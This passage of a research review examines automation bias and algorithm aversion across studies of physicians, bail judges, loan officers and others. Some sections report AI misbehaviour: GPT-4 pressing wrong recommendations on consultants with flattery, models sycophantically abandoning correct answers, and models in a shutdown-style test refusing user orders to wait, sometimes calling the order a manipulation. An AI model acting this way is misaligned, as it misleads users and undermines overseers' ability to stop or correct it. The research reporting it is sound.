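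They suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. After the grading, they asked the teachers to rate whoever had proposed the 5, and they calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect. But teachers rated the AI grader as less able than a colleague in both versions, which doesn't fit this explanation well. If the AI label increased the error by lowering the ratings, then teachers who thought less of the grader must have left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine because it seems competent.

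The effect also appeared larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Some of these estimates overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences are uncertain.

### Missing the evidence or discounting it

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to access. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with an unwarranted transfer of trust to the machine.

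In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A pilot could make the error by never looking at the instruments (weak automation bias) or by looking but trusting the checklist more (strong automation bias). The teachers who left the harsh grade in place may likewise have skipped the list of correct answers, or read it and deferred.

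Experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues come closer to the strong form. DHInsights reports that doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The doctors saw evidence that their patients had not healed but still did not notice that the treatment was useless. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study.

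Both forms of automation bias require that the person had evidence against the system's output and could have used it, so by this definition someone who follows a wrong output when nothing available contradicts it isn't biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check. Attributing a person's decision to automation bias therefore requires proof, just as calling a patient irrational for refusing a drug does.

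### Physicians who receive faulty advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

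The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians with faulty advice would have done better alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that combined the assessments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The rating also depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT-5.1's mistakes, and they may make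 the same ones.

The largest effects come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

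The first ten suggestions gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, so some of this deference was reasonable. The later errors gave them reason to trust it less, but a radiologist who isn't told the right answers has to notice an error before she can lower her opinion of the system.

Experience partly protected these radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of breast-imaging residents, also found much less automation bias among those with more training. But experts in a subject do not reliably know when to distrust a machine. In a later study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

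### Both kinds of mistake in one experiment

An experiment that counts how often people follow bad advice also has to count how often they reject good advice, because someone who rejects all advice never follows bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both for 46 physicians using CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

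The table covers the decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| | CORA right, physician wrong | Physician right, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Physician adopted or kept the right answer | 110 (64%) | 31 (65%) |
| The same, when a citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| The same, when no citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

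The physicians followed CORA much more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't deferring blindly. But CORA was right in 171 of these 219 disagreements (78%), while the physicians' final answers were right in only 141 (64%). They would have done better in these cases by always adopting CORA's answer. This supports the track-record argument for deference, at least for exam questions, where physicians have little private information because there is no patient to examine.

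The citations seem to explain much of the pattern. When physicians thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one. This was a mistake but hardly irrational, since changing one's mind in response to an apparently relevant source is normally good practice. But the numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves. Chanda and colleagues told them to ignore whether they agreed with the answer, but physicians who already found it convincing may still have rated its sources more favorably.

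Published rates of automation bias depend heavily on which decisions researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and switched to the AI's answer 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The study reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments, including many in which the AI was right and there was no bad advice to accept. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. Because the two rates count different sets of decisions, comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that one group was five times as likely to accept bad advice.

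Some evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and found no systematic difference. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to planted errors.

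### Whether "algorithm aversion" is a fair name

In the best-known experiments on people who resist algorithms, from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, for example to predict how well applicants to a business school would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

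In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. They moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. The two findings are compatible because participants in the 2019 study had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

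The subtitle of the 2015 paper says that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms, so the term "algorithm aversion" has implied irrationality from the start. How well the label fits depends on what participants had seen. Some had seen only the model's forecasts. They learned that it was less accurate than they might have hoped, but not whether the human was any better, so betting on the human wasn't clearly a mistake. The label is easier to defend for participants who saw the model do better and still bet on the human. Their payment depended only on accuracy, so they couldn't justify the choice by appealing to other values, although a short run of forecasts can be misleading.

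It may also be sensible to lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after a mistake. The person may have been briefly inattentive, while the program will probably repeat the mistake whenever it gets the same inputs. This argument is weaker when people have already seen the program's overall score, which includes its repeated mistakes.

Outside the laboratory, people often have better reasons to distrust an algorithm. Accuracy was the only goal in these experiments, so a hospital that cited them to explain why the patient with the lung clot refused would be assuming that he had no other goals and no information that the system lacked.

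In later experiments, professionals still got less from AI than they could have. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. The physicians may not have known how to question the model or how to tell its good answers from its bad ones, so the result doesn't show that they disliked it.

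Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The context improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. If the AI and the radiologist have read the same scan, part of the AI's prediction repeats evidence she has already counted. "Aversion" describes only the first mistake, and a radiologist could make both without any hostility to algorithms.

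### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

People can follow an algorithm too much on some questions and too little on others because they apply the same rule to all of them. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this rule naive advice weighting. A person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not she knows something the algorithm doesn't.

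Suppose that an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A shop manager predicts 120 for the first on a hunch. She predicts 140 for the second because she knows that a local festival, which isn't in the algorithm's data, will add 40 sales. If she averages her predictions with the algorithm's, her final answers are 110 and 120. If actual sales are 100 and 140, she misses by 10 on the first product and by 20 on the second. She should have used the algorithm's prediction for the first product and her own for the second.

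Her attitude to the algorithm was the same for both products, but an observer might diagnose algorithm aversion after seeing only the product she had a hunch about, or automation bias after seeing only the festival product.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give its advice a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm took into account, but not how it used them, reduced the error by 25%, because they could better judge when to depart from its prediction. In a third, steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction reduced the error by 34%.

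These remedies leave the decision with the person and help her use what she knows more effectively. PE-TER could do something similar by listing the facts behind its recommendation. Dr. Parker could then see whether it had already taken the patient's earlier bleed into account. If it had, the bleed would give her less reason to depart from the recommendation, and if it hadn't, she would know to add it.

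### Models that users contradict

When a person challenges an AI system, the system can reconsider, defend its answer or give in. The working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, examines how GPT-4 responded to 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

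Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes an escalation in three stages. When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When challenged further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. If the consultant still objected, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. According to Walsh, GPT-4 pressed its suggestions even when they were wrong.

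A consultant who asks for a justification should expect more arguments, so persuasive language alone doesn't show that the model responded badly. It responded badly if a good objection wouldn't have changed its answer. The consultants also chose when to push back, so the hardest challenges may have come in conversations that were already going badly. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

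The opposite fault is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that asking AI assistants whether they were sure often led them to abandon correct answers. Alnasser and colleagues give a more recent example, in which a model changed its answer for the UK's capital to Edinburgh. But a model can apologise without giving in, as GPT-4 did with the consultants, so a study that measured sycophancy by counting apologies would have misclassified GPT-4's responses.

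*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to an instruction rather than a factual objection. A model is offered imaginary marshmallows over 15 rounds, and a user then tells it to choose the smaller reward. In the active test, the model can take one marshmallow now or get two by waiting until the end, and the user orders it to take the one. In the passive test, it can start collecting one marshmallow per round or get three by waiting until the end, and the user orders it to wait. A model that obeys counts as exploitable in the active test and as stoppable in the passive test.

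Bühler and colleagues ran each test 20 times on each of 12 models. Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take the smaller reward but always obeyed the order to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both orders. Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to have misunderstood when the session ended. A model's response to such an order can change sharply from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in one trial out of 20, and its successor, Opus 4.7, obeyed in all 20.

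Bühler and colleagues suggest that a model may be protecting the user when it refuses an instruction that would lead to a loss. In this scenario, though, the model receives the marshmallows and the user loses nothing, so refusing protects only the model's own score. The model's choices were also only text and had no real effects. The researchers say they haven't established whether the results extend to factual disagreements, so a low compliance score doesn't show that a model will stand by a true statement.

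None of these studies tests whether models attribute a user's objection to bias or emotion, but some replies attribute the conflict to the user in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed the order to wait in 19 trials, and in 11 of them it called the order a test or a manipulation. This claim about the user's motives let the model discount the order. GPT-4 told a consultant that "it seems you did not provide any financial data", which attributes the problem to the user's omission.

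A direct test would give a model the same objection in calm and angry wording, vary whether the objection is correct, and record how the model explains the disagreement. If the model attributed the objection to emotion more often when the user was angry, regardless of who was right, it would be treating tone as evidence about the facts. Tests with delusional prompts can't replace this one, because the user in those conversations may really be unwell.

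### Whom people want to prevail

In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021), Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues asked 229 patients awaiting scans at a hospital in Cologne in early 2020 who should prevail when a physician and an AI system disagree. For a disagreement about diagnosis, 66.8% would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI, while 24.5% were undecided and 6.1% didn't answer. The paper's higher figure of 96.2% for the physician excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer. Fewer than half of the people who received the questionnaire completed it, and most of those who did had a history of cancer.

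*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 844 medical students in Munich in October 2019. The survey described a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm that disagree about a treatment. 82.5% of the students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The students rated each statement separately, so they could agree with more than one. They were in their first days of medical school, so their answers don't reflect clinical experience.

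Both surveys predate the public release of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since. They measured which arrangement people would accept at the time, which matters to a hospital that needs its patients' trust, but not whether physicians or AI systems are more often right. Patients may also prefer the physician for reasons other than algorithm aversion, such as wanting the final decision to rest with someone who can explain it and take responsibility for it. The patients in Cologne rated AI above physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science, so they didn't dismiss its abilities altogether.

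Stated preferences also don't reliably predict behaviour. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, yet they corrected a harsh grade less when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A patient who says he would side with his physician over an AI might likewise waver when he sees the AI's confident recommendation.

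The Munich students also rated a third statement, that the patient should choose which judgement to follow. Only 30.5% agreed, although the question was about treatment, and the right treatment depends partly on the patient's values.

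## Field studies of people who overrule algorithms

In the laboratory experiments, researchers knew the right answers, but when people overrule algorithms at work, nobody knows the answer in advance, and sometimes nobody finds out later. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed existing research and concluded that laypeople and public servants tend to overrule algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. Later field studies partly support this conclusion, but they also find that some people improve on the algorithm and that certain working conditions help them do so.

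### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, previous arrests and pending charges, and converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for the risk of a new arrest and releasing everyone else.

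Judges are free to overrule the algorithm's recommendation. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

Bail suits this kind of study because the legal aim is narrow, so a judge can't defend a bad result by citing another lawful goal. Judges also usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes, so researchers who have the reports can see most of what the judges saw.

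A judge may overrule the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks it has ranked the defendants wrongly. Only a disagreement about ranking shows who predicts better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does. The defendants she releases will commit misconduct at the same rate as the algorithm's if she differs from it only in strictness, and at a lower rate if she ranks defendants better.

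### The selective-labels problem

This comparison needs information that court records don't contain. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 defendants out of 100, but only 70 people would be on both lists. The records show what happened to the 80 people the judge released, but not what the other 10 people on the algorithm's list would have done, because she kept them in jail. Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

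Ignoring those 10 people would bias the result. If the judge had detained them for good reasons, such as a threat to a witness, the algorithm's list would look safer than it was. Medical decisions leave similar gaps in the data. If the patient with the lung clot refuses the blood thinner, the hospital learns how he does without it, but not whether he would have bled while taking it.

Angelova and colleagues get around the problem by using the fact that the court assigns judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same place and time, so the judges see similar mixes of people. When a judge releases nearly all the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, the researchers can see how often that whole group commits misconduct, including the kinds of people whom stricter judges would have detained.

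For cut-offs at which no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extend the trend line to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs gives the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.

The estimates depend on how the line is extended, but many judges release a large share of defendants, so the line doesn't have to go far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

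### How the judges compared with the algorithm

In the main analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a random draw, but that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

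The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot.

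Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released but increased the total amount of misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, about 15 would have committed misconduct instead of 13, and 17 more would have waited for trial at home. Improving the algorithm can't settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

The judges might have looked worse than they were if they cared most about preventing serious crimes and the study gave missed court dates the same weight. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with several definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type by its cost to society, and the results hardly changed. They also checked whether the weaker judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, but found that judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

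### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify with confidence which judges make up the 10%. To compare stronger and weaker judges, Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as highly skilled if she had more than a 10% probability of matching or beating the algorithm. This standard is generous, so the stronger group may include some judges who were worse than the algorithm. As a group, the stronger judges still lowered the misconduct rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker judges raised it by 3.5 points.

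Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group.

To find out what separated the stronger judges from the weaker ones, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information that the algorithm uses. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. In fact, the stronger judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. This suggests that the difference came from information the algorithm doesn't use, such as a defendant's living situation or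 a note from a pretrial officer.

The weaker judges were more likely than the stronger ones to detain people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges about what they considered when setting money bail, the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could pay.

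The stronger judges also used supervision and conditions about drugs and alcohol more, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour better.

The study's most direct evidence of irrationality doesn't depend on the algorithm. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendants, who have no connection with that person. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no clear change among the stronger judges. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The release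 rate soon returned to normal, and the misconduct rate had barely changed.

The gap between the two groups of judges is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. But the pattern is the kind of independent evidence needed to label disagreement irrational.

### Why neither figure settles how much discretion to allow

A court that looked only at the average might forbid judges to overrule the algorithm. That would prevent most of the damage done by the weaker judges, but misconduct would rise among defendants who appear before the stronger ones, and the court could no longer act on facts that the algorithm never receives. An average is also a poor guide to a single decision, since a judge with a poor record over hundreds of cases may still be right to detain a man who has just threatened a witness.

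If a court looked only at the best 10% of judges, it might let every judge overrule the algorithm freely, and the average harm would continue. A judge's past results would be better evidence that she belonged to the 10% than her long experience, which would not establish it. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who was 1 point behind the algorithm in the earlier half, after an adjustment for chance, was about 0.7 points behind it in the later half. A court could therefore give more discretion to judges with good records, but it would need many cases per judge and would have to let new judges overrule the algorithm long enough to assess their results.

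Research on other jobs also gives mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overruled hiring recommendations hired worse employees. In another, many physicians who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did no better than chance. But a third study found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know better when a guideline doesn't apply.

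### Limiting how often people can overrule

An organisation can also limit overrides without grading the people who make them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, where an AI system recommends how much of each product to stock. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three rules. Some couldn't overrule the system, some could do so freely, and some could only reduce the recommended quantity, for at most two products per machine.

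| Rule | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overruling | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overruling | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

The workers with a limit on overruling kept about two thirds of the reduction in inventory without losing sales, because they made better choices about which products to change. The gains were largest among experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing. A company would need to know its profit margins and storage costs to tell whether unlimited overruling lost money, since lower inventory also saves money.

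Random assignment should have made the three groups equally rational, yet workers dissented more usefully under a different rule than when they could overrule the algorithm freely. How well people overrule an algorithm therefore depends partly on how their organisation sets up overruling. A manager who saw only the sales lost under free overruling might blame the workers' biases instead.

*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) works out mathematically how someone should use a limited number of chances to overrule an algorithm. She should overrule a recommendation only if the gain exceeds the value of saving the chance for later. With two decisions left and one chance, that value is the probability that the next recommendation will be bad, multiplied by the average gain from correcting a bad one. For example, if the probability is 30% and the average gain is 10, she should overrule now only if she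 would gain more than 3.

A limit on overrides therefore makes people knowingly accept some bad recommendations, such as one where a correction would gain only 2. With vending machines, this might mean a few unsold drinks, but a bail judge who had used up her overrides could end up keeping someone in jail whom she would otherwise have released.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, propose limiting the algorithm instead. It could withhold its recommendation in some cases, so that people have to decide for themselves where they are likely to know better.

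### Loan officers who disagree with an algorithm

People assisted by an algorithm don't often outperform both people alone and the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared all three, and the assisted person did best in only 16. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which human evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons.

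The algorithm was already accurate, so following it was usually sensible. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explains that the gains came from the fairly few cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators whose decision-making differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this didn't improve the results.

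Evaluators benefited from noticing inconsistencies in the algorithm's output, such as highlighted factors that didn't fit together. Showing them the algorithm's explanations barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more accurate. As a result, the lender turned away fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more who would default. This conflicts with the 2021 review of government algorithms, which concluded that explanations don't improve human oversight. An explanation may be more useful when it helps someone spot an inconsistency than when it only makes the output sound reasonable.

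Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought loan officers back in mid-2023, partly to reach a broader range of clients. An AI model now recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

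For loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions were on average more profitable than the AI's recommended terms would have been. The officers did better when their notes contained what bankers call "soft information", such as a borrower's business prospects, support from family, or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours. These are correlations, and they cover only approved loans, so they don't show whether an officer was right to turn down an applicant whom the AI would have accepted.

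Chen and colleagues also report that "algorithm aversion" reduced the officers' contribution. They inferred aversion when the borrower already had loans elsewhere, which made the case more complex, or when the officer asked for financial data that the AI had already processed. Officers did add less value in these cases. But a complex case may be harder to judge, and an officer who asks for the data may be checking for a mistake. The results are a reason to discourage such requests, but they don't establish that the officers distrusted algorithms.

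### Who takes the blame for a mistake

People also follow or overrule recommendations for reasons unrelated to who is right. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky's bail system. Judges already had a risk score for each defendant. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but didn't change how the scores were calculated.

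Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for defendants at low or moderate risk, although the recommendations were based on scores judges already had. If judges had cared only about the algorithm's estimate of risk, the recommendations should have changed nothing. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, because the policy also required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

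There was also an increase of about 15 percentage points among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new about these defendants from the scores, so it is hard to attribute the increase to better information.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for some mistakes. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone without money bail can share the blame with whoever designed it if the police arrest that person again, but a judge who overrules a recommendation takes all the blame for a bad result. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't measure blame directly.

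Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants changed little. A judge who agrees with an algorithm may therefore be protecting herself, and a rise in agreement doesn't show that decisions have become more accurate.

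### When agreement counts as accuracy

An organisation that defines a correct decision as one that matches the algorithm will count every dissent as an error. The stronger and weaker bail judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, so a court that graded them this way would give them similar marks, even though the stronger judges reduced misconduct and the weaker ones increased it. This grading would also reward judges for following recommendations more often before an election.

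Clinical alerts, the warnings that software shows when a physician orders a drug, carry the same risk. Suppose two physicians each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter, and each dismisses 900. One may have dismissed only the 900 that didn't matter, while the other may have dismissed all 100 that did, along with 800 others. Because their dismissal rates are the same, only a reviewer who reads the patients' charts can tell them apart. The reviewer should also separate the alerts by type, since an allergy alert may come from an old record of mild nausea, while a kidney function alert may come from that morning's blood test.

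Measuring real outcomes removes only part of the problem, because the outcome measured may not be what the person was trying to achieve. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a company that wants to avoid two mistakes, rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one. Its managers may weigh these mistakes differently. If the company considers both mistakes equally serious, it should hire an applicant who has a 60% chance of being good. A manager who considers a bad hire twice as serious should reject the same applicant, because 2 × 40% is more than 60%. She will seem mistaken by the company's standard, even though she agrees with the company about every fact.

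The law can also require workers to overrule an algorithm. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that an algorithm helped workers make sense of new information about families. But the agencies could not investigate some reports of maltreatment on the algorithm's score alone, and they had to investigate other types of allegation however low the risk seemed. A worker who closed a high-scoring case for lack of evidence might have been following the law.

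The field studies differ in how well their outcomes match what people were trying to do.

| Study | Outcome | How well it captures the decision-maker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Missed court dates and new arrests | Closely matches the legal aim, though an arrest is not proof of a crime |
| Zhao and colleagues, vending machines | Inventory and sales | Covers much of the company's aim, but not profit or the worker's effort |
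| Wang and colleagues, loans | Defaults and wrongful rejections | Fits a lender's aim, but rejected applicants' repayment is hard to observe |
| Chen and colleagues, small-business loans | Profit compared with the AI's terms | Fits the company's aim, but officers also had approval targets to meet |
| Albright, bail | Whether the judge required money bail | Shows what judges did, not whether they were right |

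### Recording reasons and outcomes

The Chinese lender requires its officers to write down why they made each decision and what they learned in the interview. Because it also tracks each loan, researchers could test which kinds of reasons went with higher profits. Other organisations could do the same with a few entries for each case:

- the recommendation and the final decision;
- the fact or value behind any disagreement;
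- whether the algorithm already had that fact;
- what happened afterwards, including results that mattered to the person affected.

Suppose physicians overrule PE-TER's recommendation of a full dose 200 times. In 100 cases they cite an earlier bleed that was missing from its data, and in the rest they write only "clinical judgement". The hospital can compare each group of patients with similar patients who received the full dose. If the patients with an earlier bleed did better without the full dose, while the other group did worse, the hospital should keep accepting the first reason and question the second. It should also add earlier bleeds to PE-TER's data. Angelova and colleagues likewise suggest giving algorithms the private information that the best judges use.

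The comparison is only fair if the patients are alike. Physicians may overrule PE-TER for their frailest patients, who would do worse on any treatment. The hospital could assign cases to physicians at random, as the lender does with its officers, and compare physicians who overrule often with those who rarely do. It would also have to follow patients whose physicians accepted the recommendation, to find errors that both PE-TER and the physician missed.

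People may also write down whatever reason is easiest to defend. A bail judge influenced by a defendant's race is unlikely to say so in a log. Reviewers can look for patterns that the stated reasons don't explain, such as the drop in release rates after an unrelated violent crime.

How an organisation uses the log will affect what people put in it. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began evaluating its officers partly on the quality of approved loans, such as their default rate. Afterwards, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm, but the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to fatigue and algorithm aversion grew. Albright's results suggest that if managers punish every overruling that turns out badly, people will follow the algorithm to protect themselves, even when they have information it lacks.

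## Chatbots that screen users for delusion or distress

Chatbot companies use software to screen what users type, and if the text suggests delusion, mania or thoughts of suicide, the chatbot may reply differently. The company seldom learns whether the user really was unwell. By contrast, when a bail judge overrules a risk score and releases a defendant, court records usually show whether the defendant came back for trial.

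The screening can flag a user who hasn't disagreed with the chatbot. But if she holds an unusual belief and the chatbot tells her it is false, her disagreement can look like another symptom.

### Why developers added screening

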